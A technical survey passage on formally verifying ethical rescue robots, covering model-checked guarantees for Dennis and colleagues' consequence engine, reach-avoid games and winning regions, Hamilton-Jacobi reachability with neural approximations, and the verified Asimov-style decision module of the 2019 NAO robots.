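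### When a conditional claim is true for the wrong reason

Logicians call a claim such as "if A, then B" vacuously true when it holds only because A is false. This can be harmless, and even desirable, since a conditional guarantee should not require a rescue on a trace where nobody goes near the hole. But if A is false on every trace, the guarantee holds for any robot, and we learn nothing about this robot's behavior by proving it.

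A designer can test for this by using the checker to try to prove that the condition never holds, written here as □¬(danger ∧ path). If the proof succeeds, the person is never in danger with a safe path available, so the conditional guarantee is empty. Otherwise, the checker returns a counterexample, a trace in which the person is in danger and a safe path is available. That trace is worth inspecting because the condition might arise only in unusual cases in the model.

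Another test is to replace the robot with one that stands still and rerun the proof. The guarantee should fail. If it still holds, it does not depend on the robot's decisions. This test would have immediately exposed the error in the printed bracketing.

Neither test detects a subtler problem, which Dennis and colleagues noticed in their own result. They had not necessarily expected to prove the guarantee for both people, because if both were in danger at once and the robot had a safe path to each, it would have to choose one, and the guarantee for the other could fail. But whenever both people moved towards the hole together, the hole was between the robot and person 2. The robot then had no safe path to person 2, so the guarantee did not require it to rescue them, and it could save person 1.

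A better-placed robot could do worse by this standard. Suppose a robot has clear lines to both people and saves one while the other falls. It has rescued as many people as the robot in the corner, but only it has broken a guarantee. The condition would be fairer if it covered only moments when a single person is in danger. A separate guarantee could then require the robot to save at least one person when two are in danger and both are within reach.

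### How often person 2 falls

In AJPF, even a very unlikely counterexample refutes a claim. To find out how likely the falls were, the researchers exported the program from AJPF to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. PRISM calculates the probability that a property holds in a model where every step has a probability. The result has no sampling error, unlike a percentage based on 33 runs in an arena.

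The log contains the output of two runs, made before and after a change to the program.

| Question put to PRISM | 30 September 2014 | 6 October 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the robot reach its target? | 1 | 1 |
| Does person 1 fall? | 0.125 | 0 |
| Does person 2 stay out of the hole throughout? | 0.71875 | 0.71875 |
| Do both people fall? | 0.0625 | 0 |

On 1 October Dennis changed the engine to add the harm scores for the two people instead of using only the worse one. Suppose both people are next to the hole and the robot can reach only person 1. In Winfield's example, a fall counts 10 and a collision 4. Under the original rule, saving person 1 scores 10, because person 2 still falls. Doing nothing also scores 10, so the engine has no reason to save anyone. When the scores are added, saving person 1 gives 14 and doing nothing gives 20.

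This removed the risk to person 1, which had been one in eight. All of that risk came from cases where the robot could have reached person 1 but did not, because someone else could not be saved.

The revised program's model is finite, with 58 states, so a zero probability of a fall means that no trace leads to one. "Person 1 never falls" is therefore true on every trace, which is stronger than the conditional guarantee. The original claim about both people is false only because of person 2, so only person 2 needs the conditional guarantee. The earlier version of the program shows that the danger to person 1 was nevertheless real.

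Showing that an event has probability 1 is slightly weaker than proving that it happens on every trace. If a person on the strip tosses a fair coin at each tick to decide whether to walk, and nothing stops them, they reach the hole with probability 1, but there is still a trace on which they never walk. This difference doesn't affect the result for the robot's arrival, which AJPF had already proved on all traces.

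The figures must also exclude anything that happens after the robot reaches its goal. If the people kept tossing coins after the robot's program ended, person 1 would eventually fall in any trace where the robot had not already stopped them, and PRISM could not have returned zero.

### Two readings of 0.71875

Dennis and colleagues give 0.71875, or 23/32, as the probability that person 2 *falls*. In the Verifiable Autonomy project's log, however, the query that produced this figure was for the probability that person 2 *never* falls. On that reading, the probability of a fall is 1 − 0.71875 = 0.28125, or 9/32.

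The paper's result for person 1 matches the run of 6 October, so its figure for person 2 very probably comes from the same run, with the meaning reversed in the writing. If so, person 2 falls in a little over a quarter of cases, and the paper's remark about a "high chance" of person 2 falling is too strong. Either way, the refutation holds, and so does the explanation that the robot's move to the corner causes the falls. The exact figure also deserves some caution because Dennis mentions in the log a bug in how the exported model labelled its end states, which she had worked around but not fixed.

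The probabilities differ greatly from the results of the 2014 trials. Dennis and colleagues attribute this mainly to the crudeness of the grid, where the robot can get anywhere in one time step. The people on the grid also stop and start at random, whereas the stand-ins in the arena drove steadily, with only slight variation in their starting times and directions.

The movement rule also makes dithering impossible, because a rescue on the grid takes a single step and the robot cannot turn back halfway. A model checker could have searched every trace of this grid without finding dithering, which was common in the real arena.

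### Why the way was blocked

The hole is only part of the explanation. Under the straight-line rule, the robot cannot reach all eight squares around the hole from any one position, because at least one is always hidden behind it. But unlike the five-square strip, which is a corridor, the grid has open floor on every side of the hole, so there is always a route around it.

The movement rule makes routes around the hole useless. From the corner (4,0), the robot could go along the edge to (1,0) and then straight up column 1 to a person at (1,3) without touching the hole. But those two straight moves take two time steps, and by then the person may have fallen. It is strange that the robot can cross the whole floor in one time step but can't turn a corner on the way. If it could turn, it would reach person 2 in time, and this particular counterexample would disappear.

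A more realistic robot would not necessarily do better. The straight-line rule makes the robot much too fast as well as too rigid. A robot that moved one square at a time, like the people, could turn freely but would still need several steps to get round the hole from the far corner, so the rescue would fail because of distance. Fixing only the straight-line rule would remove the fault that causes this counterexample but keep the unrealistic speed that hides others.

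The robot's first move also matters. From its starting square, (0,2), it can reach every square next to the hole except the three on the far side, in column 3. The people start in the same column as the robot and would normally approach the hole from the near side, so the robot would have had a clear line to either of them if it had stayed where it was. Instead it moved to the corner, which put the hole between it and person 2. The goal, (4,2), is an even worse place to help from, because the robot can't reach any of the three squares in column 1 from there.

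However, a robot that waited at its start until both people were safe would never reach its target on traces where the people stand still forever, so the one property that AJPF proved without conditions would no longer hold.

Dennis and colleagues suggest that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares, which on this grid are presumably the two far corners. Sometimes the robot would end up on person 2's side of the hole, but at other times the hole would separate it from person 1. This is fairer to person 2, but it divides the risk between the two people rather than removing it.

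The robot cannot tell that the corner is a bad place to be, because the engine simulates only one action at a time. Moving to the corner harms nobody in the first step, so the engine allows it. The harm comes a step later, when person 2 is next to the hole and every remaining action leaves them there. The researchers acknowledge that the system cannot recognise when an action may lead to a situation in which all the later options are unethical.

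A longer simulation would not necessarily help, because the engine can predict a person's movements only once the person has started walking. If it simulated two actions and assumed that a motionless person stays motionless, the corner would still look harmless. It would have to account for what people might do next, including things they have shown no sign of doing, and reject any move that could leave it unable to help.

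The conditional guarantee does not encourage this kind of foresight. It applies only when a safe path exists from the robot's position, and the robot chooses its position. When the robot goes to the corner, it makes the condition false for person 2, so the guarantee no longer requires it to save them. A robot that always kept the hole between itself and everyone else would satisfy the guarantee without saving anybody. A guarantee would count the first move against the robot only if it depended on what the robot could have achieved before making that move.

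## Finding the positions from which rescue can be guaranteed

A designer can count the robot's move to the far corner as a mistake only if they know the positions from which the robot could still have guaranteed a rescue. One way to find these positions is to treat the rescue as a game between the robot and the person.

The person counts as an opponent in this game, even though they aren't trying to fall, because a guarantee has to hold whatever they do. The calculation therefore allows them every move in the model, including the worst one. A state consists of the robot's position, the person's position and whose turn it is. The winning region is the set of states from which the robot can force a rescue whatever the person does.

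### Working backwards from the rescue

The calculation starts with the states in which the robot has stopped the person, and adds earlier states round by round. Call the starting set W₀, and strike out every robot move that enters the hazard. Each round then builds a larger set from the previous one:

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∪ {robot's turn, and some move leads into Wᵢ} ∪ {person's turn, and every move leads into Wᵢ}.

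Each round adds the positions where it is the robot's turn and at least one move leads into the set, because the robot can choose that move. It also adds the positions where it is the person's turn and every move leads into the set, because the person might make any of them. The set is complete when a round adds nothing new. Bose, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Generalised Reachability Games Revisited*, call the completed set an attractor and point out that the time needed to compute it grows only in proportion to the number of moves in the game.

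The rounds also determine how the robot moves. From a state added to the set in round i, it moves to one added in an earlier round. The round number therefore decreases with every step, which gives the decreasing quantity that a liveness proof needs, and the robot reaches the person within i steps.

The robot cannot guarantee a rescue from any position outside the finished set. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) explains that no robot move leads from outside the set into it, and that on the person's turn at least one move stays outside. If the person keeps making such moves, no controller can make the robot rescue them. This result is stronger than a model checker's counterexample, which rules out only the controller being tested.

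### A worked example

The following example is invented. The floor is a five-by-five grid, with cells written as (column, row) and numbered from 1 to 5, and there is a hole at (3,3). A woman at (1,3) is walking along row 3 towards the hole, and on each turn she either takes a step or pauses. The robot moves first. It can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, but it may not enter the hole. To save her, it must be on (2,3) before she enters that cell, because the next cell in her path is the hole.

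The table shows how many moves the robot needs to reach (2,3) safely from each cell.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Row 3 | Person | 0 | Hole | 4 | 5 |
| Row 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Row 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

W₀ contains the states with the robot on (2,3) and the woman still on (1,3). The first round adds the states where it is the robot's turn and it is one move away, on (2,2) or (2,4). The second round checks the woman's turn with the robot on (2,2). If she pauses, the robot can still save her, but if she walks, she reaches (2,3) and the robot is too late. A state is excluded if any of her moves can prevent the rescue, so this round adds nothing and the calculation stops. The robot can guarantee a rescue only from (2,2), (2,3) and (2,4).

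The hole's position as an obstacle explains little of this, because it lengthens the robot's route from only two cells, (4,3) and (5,3). From (4,3), the safe route around the hole takes four moves, and the straight route through it would take two. If the woman walks without pausing, the robot has time for only one move, which is too few for either route. The hole prevents a rescue from (4,3) only if she delays long enough for the robot to make two or three moves, which would be enough for the straight route but not for the safe one.

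Now suppose that she pauses with probability 1/2 on each turn. A robot that is k moves away arrives in time if she pauses on all k − 1 turns before its last move, so its probability of success is (1/2)^(k−1). From (4,3) this is 1/8. It would be 1/2 if the robot could cross the hole unharmed, so in this position the ban on entering the hole lowers her chance of survival by 3/8.

The result also depends on how she can move. Suppose she can also turn up or down, and the robot can stop her only by occupying the cell she wants to enter. The same three cells still guarantee her safety. Once the robot is on (2,3), it can respond to each of her steps by moving to whichever of the eight cells around the hole is nearest to her. This keeps her from getting next to the hole, but the robot can never leave. If she can also step diagonally, she can go from (1,3) to (2,2), (2,3) or (2,4). All three cells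 touch the hole and the robot can occupy only one of them, so no starting position guarantees a rescue.

### Two people at once

If a second person starts on (5,3) and walks towards the hole from the other side, the cells that guarantee this person's rescue are, by symmetry, (4,2), (4,3) and (4,4). The two sets have no cell in common, so no position guarantees rescue for both people.

Even if the two sets overlapped, the robot might not be able to save both people. If they always paused once before walking, the robot would have two moves, and (3,2) would belong to both sets. A robot there could save either person but not both, because saving one would use up both moves. Bose and colleagues prove a general condition for games in which a player must visit several targets, each a single state. The winning regions for the targets must nest inside one another, and the game must start in the innermost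 one. Otherwise, reaching one target can put another out of reach.

They also distinguish between guaranteeing particular targets and guaranteeing a number of them. In one of their examples, a player can guarantee visiting two of five targets, but the opponent decides which two. The only particular target she can guarantee is a different one, and going there means giving up the other four. Likewise, a robot may be able to guarantee that it will save at least one of two people without being able to guarantee either person's rescue. When every target is a single state, a computer can find in polynomial time the largest set of particular targets to guarantee, but maximising the number visited is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

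### Robots that don't move in squares

Real robots move continuously, and the corresponding games are called reach-avoid games. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games*, describe the motion by an equation dx/dt = f(x, u, v), where x is the state, u is the robot's control and v is whatever the opponent does. A function l is zero or negative at the target, and a function h is positive inside the hazard. Each starting state x at time t then has a value:

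V(x,t) = inf over robot strategies, sup over v, of max{ l at the deadline, largest h along the way }.

The maximum measures the worse of two failures, missing the target and entering the hazard. The robot tries to make it small and the opponent tries to make it large. If V is zero or negative, the robot can reach the target at the deadline and stay out of the hazard, whatever the opponent does. The robot may respond to what the opponent has done so far, but not to its future actions.

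A rescuer may also arrive early. For this case Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, score a history by

min over τ of max{ l at time τ, largest g up to time τ },

where g plays the part of h. The score is zero or negative if at some moment τ the robot is at the target and has not yet touched the hazard. This is the "until" sentence with a deadline, and it has a similar gap, because it ignores everything after the arrival. A robot that reaches the person and then rolls into the hole still wins. Fisac and colleagues mention a stricter score that would exclude this, but they don't pursue it.

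Their algorithm resembles the one for the grid. It starts at the deadline and steps backwards in time. At each step it updates V on the assumption that both players move as well as they can. It then lowers V to l wherever l is smaller, which adds the states where the robot has already arrived, and raises V to g wherever g is larger, which removes the states inside the hazard.

In one example from Fisac and colleagues, a vehicle with speed 0.5 has to meet a moving target while a square obstacle comes down at speed 1. With 0.2 time units left, the obstacle cuts off part of the region below the target. With 0.4 left, the vehicle has time to drive round the obstacle from some of the nearby positions, but not from a triangle directly below it, where the faster obstacle will hit the vehicle. They call this triangle the obstacle's "shadow".

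The method handles moving targets only if their motion is known in advance. A person who chooses freely where to walk has to be modeled as the opponent in the game, and their position has to be part of the state.

### States in which it is already too late

Roboticists have studied the shadow as a set of "inevitable collision states". Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* defines these as states from which a collision eventually occurs no matter what trajectory the robot follows. LaValle's textbook, in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle two metres from a wall at 100 km/h, which can no longer avoid a collision by braking or steering.

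A rescue involves two sets of this kind. One contains the states in which the robot can no longer avoid the hole. The other contains every state outside the winning region, where the robot can no longer be sure of saving the person. Although a robot in an inevitable collision state is certain to crash, the person may still survive from a state outside the winning region, because they may pause or turn round.

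### How to make rescue possible from more places

In the worked example, the number of cells from which a rescue is guaranteed depends on how many moves the robot can make before the woman takes her first step.

| Moves available | Cells that guarantee rescue (out of 23) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 23 |

A robot that moves two cells per turn has nine such cells instead of three. With a real robot, higher speed also enlarges the set of states in which it can no longer avoid the hole, and LaValle notes that this set grows dramatically. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs half a metre to stop from 1 m/s and two metres from 2 m/s, so it may have to drive below its top speed near the hole.

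A spoken warning has the same effect as doubling the speed if it always makes her pause for one turn. If she can ignore it in the model, the winning region stays at three cells, although her chances may still improve a good deal. If the robot learns of the danger one turn late, it can guarantee a rescue only if it is already on (2,3).

Waiting nearer to the hole puts the robot inside the region from which rescue can be guaranteed, without enlarging that region. This works for one person, but with people on both sides, the robot has to choose whom to wait for.

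A second robot helps because either one can make the rescue. If the robots start in random cells, the chance that at least one is in the right place rises from 13% to 25%. Two robots can also protect both people, with one in each set. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (2026) gives a similar general result for games in which an attacker tries to reach a target and defenders try to intercept. In a rescue, the person is the attacker and the hole is the target. The attacker can safely reach a point if and only if it could do so against each defender alone, so another defender can rule out points but never add any.

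A barrier removes moves from the person instead of adding moves for the robot. A rail between (2,3) and the hole protects the woman wherever the robot is, but it does not protect the person on the other side. A rail all the way round the hole protects everyone without the robot.

### Computing the region for a real robot

Computing time grows linearly with the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the situation. Fisac and colleagues solved one three-dimensional game in about 3 minutes. An older method, which treats time as a fourth dimension, took about 1 hour and 50 minutes.

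Faster hardware and software have since made small problems much quicker to solve. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) recompute a three-dimensional region 112 times a second on a workstation graphics card, and a four-dimensional one 61 times a second. A robot could therefore update its region whenever the wind, the floor or its estimate of a person's speed changes, instead of relying on a map computed beforehand.

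A rescue needs at least four dimensions, two for the robot's position and two for the person's. An encounter between two aircraft in open sky can be described by their relative position and heading alone, but a rescue can't, because the hole is fixed to the floor. Weekly and Bayen's fast four-dimensional result uses 31 grid points along each axis. In a room ten metres wide, the points would be 33 centimetres apart, more than half the width of the hole in the 2014 trials. With 51 points per axis, one computation takes 0.22 seconds. Adding the headings of the robot and person would multiply the number of points in the 31-point grid by 961, and Weekly and Bayen say other methods remain the right tools above four dimensions.

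One such method, from *Reach-Avoid Differential game with Reachability Analysis for UAVs* (2025), splits a nine-dimensional drone interception game into a horizontal and a vertical game. Even if the defender can win each game separately, the attacker may reach its goal before the defender has caught it vertically, so the guarantee holds only from more restricted regions.

Neural networks offer another way past the limit. DeepReach, a method from 2021, trains a network to approximate V without a grid, but it penalises errors in both directions equally, so the network may classify an unsafe state as safe. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) trains its network to err on the side of caution. Givens and colleagues tested both networks as safety filters in simulated aircraft encounters, starting from states that the exact solution had confirmed as safe. Against an adversary that steered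 straight at the aircraft, 4.6% of the DeepReach runs ended in a collision and none of the ConDR runs did. In a six-dimensional version of the encounter, the rates were 3.4% for DeepReach and 2.1% for ConDR, and a perfect filter would have prevented these collisions. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of their modified equation never classifies an unsafe state as safe, but a trained network only approximates that solution, and checking it on finitely many samples gives a probabilistic assurance.

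These tests only required the aircraft to avoid something, but a rescuer also has to reach a goal. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) reports that standard DeepReach training fails on a spacecraft docking problem that combines the two requirements, partly because the training signal almost vanishes in much of the state space. The paper adds simulated trajectories to the training data. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) includes a comparison in which DeepReach trajectories drift into the obstacle they were supposed to avoid on the way to a goal.

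Some researchers quantify the remaining doubt. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) certifies a region with a failure rate ε and a confidence level 1 − β. With ε = 0.01, for instance, a state in the certified region is a winning state with probability at least 99%. The 1% covers errors in the computed region. The guarantee does not depend on how people usually behave, because the opponent may still do anything the model allows.

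### How bad a person to assume

Few people behave like the worst-case person. Most look where they are going and would not change direction at every step to defeat a robot. Planning for the worst case can also make a robot useless. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that, in crowds, so many states count as inevitable collisions that the robot has to stop and wait too often. They instead estimate the probability of a collision and let the robot accept some risk. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) similarly uses a network that learns the probability of success in reach-avoid problems.

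But any milder assumption needs its own justification. The robot's 1/8 chance of success from (4,3) depends on the woman pausing half the time. If she pauses with probability 0.8, the robot succeeds in 51% of cases, and if she pauses with probability 0.2, in fewer than 1%. Even knowing the correct average pause rate isn't enough. Suppose that half of all people stand still for good and the other half never pause. Observers would again record a pause in half of all first turns, but from (4,3) the robot would now save the half who stand still, and the other half would fall.

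The worst case rests on assumptions too, as the diagonal steps showed. But these are limits, such as a top walking speed, and a single observation of someone walking faster is enough to refute one. A wrong probability is much harder to notice. This seems a good reason to base the guarantee on limits, as long as the robot uses probabilities to choose its moves outside the winning region. Every move there loses against the worst-case person, so the worst-case analysis gives the robot no reason to set off. Under the assumed probabilities, however, setting off at once from (4,3) saves the woman one time in eight.

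In Weekly and Bayen's simulation of six firefighting drones, a program maps which drone can reach each place first and which places none can reach within ten minutes. If a fire starts in one of the unreachable places, no drone leaves until the wind or the drones' positions change. That rule is sensible there because the wind is known and "unreachable" means that no drone would arrive in time. A dispatcher that applied the same rule to people outside the winning region would abandon some whom a robot could have saved.

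## Humanoid robots with a verified decision module

Outside the winning region, nobody can guarantee that the robot will save the person, but the robot still has to choose what to do. A designer can try to prove that the robot never takes an option that it predicts to be worse for the person than another option it has. This least-bad-choice property concerns only the robot's decision, so it can hold on a trace where the person falls.

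### The consequence engine on its own

Dennis and colleagues proved a property of this kind in 2015, in the same paper that reported the falls on the grid. They removed the grid and gave the consequence engine four abstract actions, defined only by their predicted outcomes. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the person in the hole, the robot in the hole, the person in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 possible predictions for each action and 65,536 for the four actions together, and the model checker AJPF checked them all.

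One theorem shows that if the engine selects an action that it predicts will leave a person in the hole, it predicts the same of the other three actions. A companion theorem shows that if the selected action puts the robot in the hole, each of the others either does the same or leaves the person in the hole or in a collision.

The scores from Winfield's example show why the theorem about people is true. An action that leaves a person in the hole scores at least 10 for people, and any other action scores at most 4. The engine takes the lowest score, so it chooses an action that leaves a person in the hole only if every available action does. The model checker verifies that the program follows this rule. Because the actions are abstract, the result doesn't depend on the grid or on the strange way the robot moves there.

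The theorem would not have exposed the fault that Dennis corrected on 1 October 2014. Because of that fault, the engine had no basis for choosing to save one person when another could not be saved. The engine's predictions record that a person is in the hole, but the theorem does not take into account how many people are. If somebody will fall whatever the robot does, any action satisfies the theorem, including one that saves nobody.

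### An ethical layer for humanoid robots

The robotics half of the project had moved from wheeled robots to humanoids. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) used two NAO robots, each a little under 60 centimetres tall. One stood in for the person, and the other carried an "Ethical Layer", a component that checks what the robot's ordinary controller is about to do and can command a different action. They kept this layer separate from the controller so that engineers could reuse it on other robots, change its rules, and verify it without analysing the rest of the software.

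This layer still used a numerical score. For a robot that ends up d metres from the danger, the score was

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

which is about 0.08 at the danger itself, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. If the person was safe and had given no order, the layer added the person's score to the robot's. Otherwise it counted only the person's. With one stand-in this worked, and in the rescue trials the robot went closer to the danger than the stand-in it was stopping.

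Then Vanderelst and Winfield sent two stand-ins towards two dangerous places. The robot went to the one farther from danger, which they had not foreseen. The layer chose the single action with the highest total score. One action could stop only one stand-in, and the formula gives a higher score for stopping someone far from danger than for stopping someone close to it. A sensible rescuer would go first to whoever has less time left, then try to reach the other.

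They hoped formal verification would expose surprises like this before anyone ran the robot. But a model checker needs a finite number of cases, and a score based on distances can take infinitely many values.

### How the 2019 robot chooses a task

In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, replaced the score with a series of comparisons. Their robot is also a NAO. Its controller breaks goals into tasks and tasks into movements, and the ethical layer sits between tasks and movements. A task here is just a place to walk to. About once a second, the layer goes through these steps:

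1. The controller proposes its tasks, which are to walk to object A or to object B.
2. A simulation module predicts where each task would leave the robot and the person. It assumes that the person walks in a straight line to whichever object is closest to their line of travel, doesn't know which objects are dangerous, and stops if the robot comes within half a metre.
3. If every proposed task would let the person get too close to danger, a planner module adds three more. Each is a point on the person's predicted path. One is the earliest point that the robot can reach in time, and the other two are spaced equally beyond it.
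4. The simulation module tests the new tasks too. The decision module then compares all the tasks and passes the best one on.

A recorder, which the researchers call an ethical black box, logs the data and reasoning behind each decision.

When the decision module compares two tasks, it goes down a list and stops at the first difference. It prefers the task that

1. leaves the person farther from danger (First Law);
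2. brings the robot closer to a place the person has ordered it to go (Second Law);
3. leaves the robot farther from danger (Third Law);
4. gives the robot a longer wait at the interception point, if the person is still far from danger (rule 4a), or a shorter walk, if the person is close to it (rule 4b).

Bremner and colleagues added rules 4a and 4b to Asimov's three laws. A robot that arrives early has some time to spare if the simulation misjudged anyone's speed, and one that walks a shorter distance is less likely to fall.

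Thresholds keep small differences between tasks from deciding the module's choice. In most of the trials, the threshold for the person's distance from danger was 1.5 metres. If two tasks would leave the person 1.6 and 2.5 metres from danger, the module counts them as tied and moves on to the next item. If at least one task falls short of the threshold, the module picks the one with the greater distance. The thresholds are therefore part of the robot's ethics, since raising the one for the robot's own danger, for example, would make it more likely to protect itself.

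### Five trials

The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres. Two objects, A marked as dangerous and B as safe, stood on the side opposite the robots' starting places. Four cameras tracked everything. The stand-in walked at about 0.02 metres per second and the rescuer at about 0.04.

| Trial | Stand-in | Rescuer's destination | What the rescuer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stands still | A, its own goal | Went to B instead |
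| Obedience | Stands still | A, on the person's orders | Went to A |
| Rescue | Walks towards A | B, its own goal | Stopped the stand-in, then went to B |
| Rescue against orders | Walks towards A | A, on the person's orders | Stopped the stand-in, then went to A |
| Rescue with rule 4a | Walks towards A | B, its own goal | Stopped the stand-in nearer to A, then went to B |

In the plain rescue trial, the decision module chose among five tasks. Walking to A, to B or to the farthest interception point would have let the stand-in come too close to A. Walking to either of the other two interception points would have kept the stand-in far enough away but put the rescuer in danger, so the module chose the less dangerous of the two. The simulated travel times were inaccurate, so the rescuer came in from the side instead of waiting on the path, but it kept correcting its target and still arrived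 in time.

Rule 4a produced a better interception, with the rescuer on the path ahead of the stand-in, at a point closer to the danger. A later interception point gives the rescuer more spare time, because each extra 20 centimetres along the path adds ten seconds to the stand-in's journey and at most five to the rescuer's. But it leaves less room for a second attempt if the first one fails. The researchers also had to reduce the danger thresholds from 1.5 metres to one metre to fit this trial into the arena.

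Each of the five is a single trial. Bremner and colleagues describe them as representative of others with the same settings, but don't report how many others there were or how often the robot succeeded. No trial tested rule 4b. None was a blocked rescue either, because the hazard was at the end of the stand-in's path, not between the two robots.

The stand-in's low speed also made the task easier. It moved two centimetres between decisions. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second would cover 1.4 metres in that time, nearly the whole danger threshold.

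### What the model checker proved

For the verification, the researchers automatically translated the decision module from Python into a form that AJPF can check. They replaced everything around the module with an environment that supplies every possible input. These inputs include only the results of comparing tasks, not the distances themselves. On each of the three laws, either task can be better or they can tie. On walking distance and waiting time, one task is always better. Together with the belief about whether the person is close to danger, this gives up to 216 combinations for two tasks.

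AJPF proved a property for each law, each in under a minute. For the First Law, the module never selects a task if the other one is better for the person. For the Second, it selects a task that leaves the robot farther from where it has been ordered to go only if the other task is worse for the person. For the Third, it selects a task that is less safe for the robot only if the other task is worse for the person or for carrying out the order.

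*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, which returned to this proof in 2024, states the Third Law result more simply, saying that the robot selects a plan that violates the Third Law only when all the other plans violate the First or Second. This is slightly too strong. In the plain rescue trial, the rescuer put itself in danger even though one of the tasks it rejected violated neither of the higher laws. That task would have put the robot in even more danger.

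In the Third Law property printed in 2019, the symbols for danger to the person and danger to the robot are swapped. The "if" part therefore describes a robot that has selected a task although the other task was better for the person. The module never does this, so the printed formula is vacuously true. The accompanying explanation in words is correct, so the swap is probably another notation error, like the misplaced bracket in 2015.

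With three tasks there are three pairs to compare, and the number of combinations rises to about 2.5 million. The researchers gave up on this check after a week. They also tried to prove that the module always selects a task eventually, but the checker quickly returned a counterexample. In it, the environment supplied circular comparisons (task 1 better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1), so no task was best and the module selected none.

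The three properties for Asimov's laws all begin "if the module selects this task", so a module that never selects anything satisfies all of them. Safety properties usually have this weakness, so the claim that some task is eventually selected is needed to rule out such a module.

Real distances cannot produce such a circle. If every distance beyond the threshold counts as equal to the threshold, each comparison is between two numbers, and numbers have a consistent order. Bremner and colleagues therefore restricted the environment to consistent comparisons. With that assumption, AJPF proved all four properties for three tasks. Checking each of the three laws took between 64 and 76 hours on a model with 1,708,076 states.

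Bremner and colleagues consider the three-task case sufficient because the planner adds three tasks, but the robot in the rescue trials compared five, since the controller's own two remain on the list. This difference probably does not affect the properties about the laws. The module selects a task only if it beats every other task in a direct comparison, so adding tasks cannot invalidate a property that concerns only two of them.

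### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers the module's operation from receiving the comparison results to selecting a task. It does not cover the tracking cameras, the prediction of where the person is going, the planner's choice of interception points, or the robot's walking. If the cameras put the person in the wrong place, the module can select a task that is correct for that position but wrong for the person's actual one.

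The proof does not cover even the arithmetic of the comparisons, because the environment supplies the results. The inequalities in the printed definition of the comparison are reversed, so read literally, it ranks higher the task that leaves the person closer to danger. If the program had contained the same error, AJPF would still have verified it. The trials are the evidence that the program did not contain the error, since a robot with that error would not have set out to stop anyone.

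Bremner and colleagues defend the proof's narrow scope by arguing that the world is too unpredictable for anyone to prove that a robot will always act rightly, whereas it is possible to prove that its choices rest on the right reasons. Their argument has merit, because a proof about whether people fall needs a model of how people walk, and no longer holds if somebody walks differently. The decision module's proof doesn't need such a model. It is also useful after an accident. If investigators can see from the log that the module received bad predictions and chose correctly among them, they know to look at the simulator or the cameras.

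But when every option is bad, a correct choice still leaves the person unprotected. This happens in the 2015 paper, although the paper doesn't emphasize it. When the robot was in the corner of the grid and had no move that could save person 2, the theorem about the consequence engine still held. The theorem applies to each decision separately, so the robot's earlier move into the corner didn't affect the result.

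It also compares each decision only with the options on the list, so the best choice is easier to make when the list is shorter. If the planner never generated an interception point, the decision module would have only A and B to choose from, and it could let the person walk into danger without violating any of the proved properties.

To turn the least-bad-choice property into a guarantee of rescue, a designer would have to show that the list contains a task that saves the person, that the simulator identifies it as one, and that the robot carries it out. The winning region helps with the first requirement by showing which positions allow a saving move. The designer would also have to rule out dithering, because the 2019 robot, like the 2014 one, chooses again in every cycle, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it will stay with a rescue it has begun.

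### Why a veto rescues nobody

In early designs for ethical robots, the ethical component could veto the controller's harmful actions but couldn't propose others. This would have been a problem in the plain rescue trial, where the controller proposed walking to A or to B, and either would have let the stand-in come too close to danger. A component with only a veto could have rejected both, but the robot would then have stood still while the stand-in walked on.

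The consequence engines of 2014 and 2015 avoided this problem because they received a list of points all over the floor, some of which happened to be good places to stop someone. Filtering such a list can produce a rescue. Bremner and colleagues point out that this approach is practical only when there are few possible actions, and that it requires rewriting the controller, which the ethical layer was supposed to leave unchanged.

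The computer security paper *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program run. As Basin (2012) summarizes the result, the monitor can enforce only policies that a safety property can describe. Its only veto is to halt the program before a forbidden step. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no single step violates it. The monitor therefore has no step to block, and halting the program would only ensure that the good thing never happens.

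So a monitor that can only halt the robot cannot enforce "the robot eventually reaches the person". It also cannot enforce "the person never enters the hole", although this is a safety property and Schneider's result might suggest otherwise. In the original security setting, halting the program prevents the violation. Here the person takes the forbidden step, and halting the robot does not stop the person from walking. Later work on enforcement therefore distinguishes the steps that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

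Other monitors can do more than halt. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes some that suppress individual actions, some that insert actions, and "edit automata", which do both. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) explains that edit automata can enforce some liveness properties as well as safety properties. The 2019 robot's ethical layer works in much the same way, since it can set aside the controller's task and insert a walk to an interception point. This makes a rescue possible, but the layer can only insert actions the robot can perform. If every route that would arrive in time runs through the hole and the hole would stop the robot, the layer has no useful action to insert.

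### Verified components in 2025 and 2026

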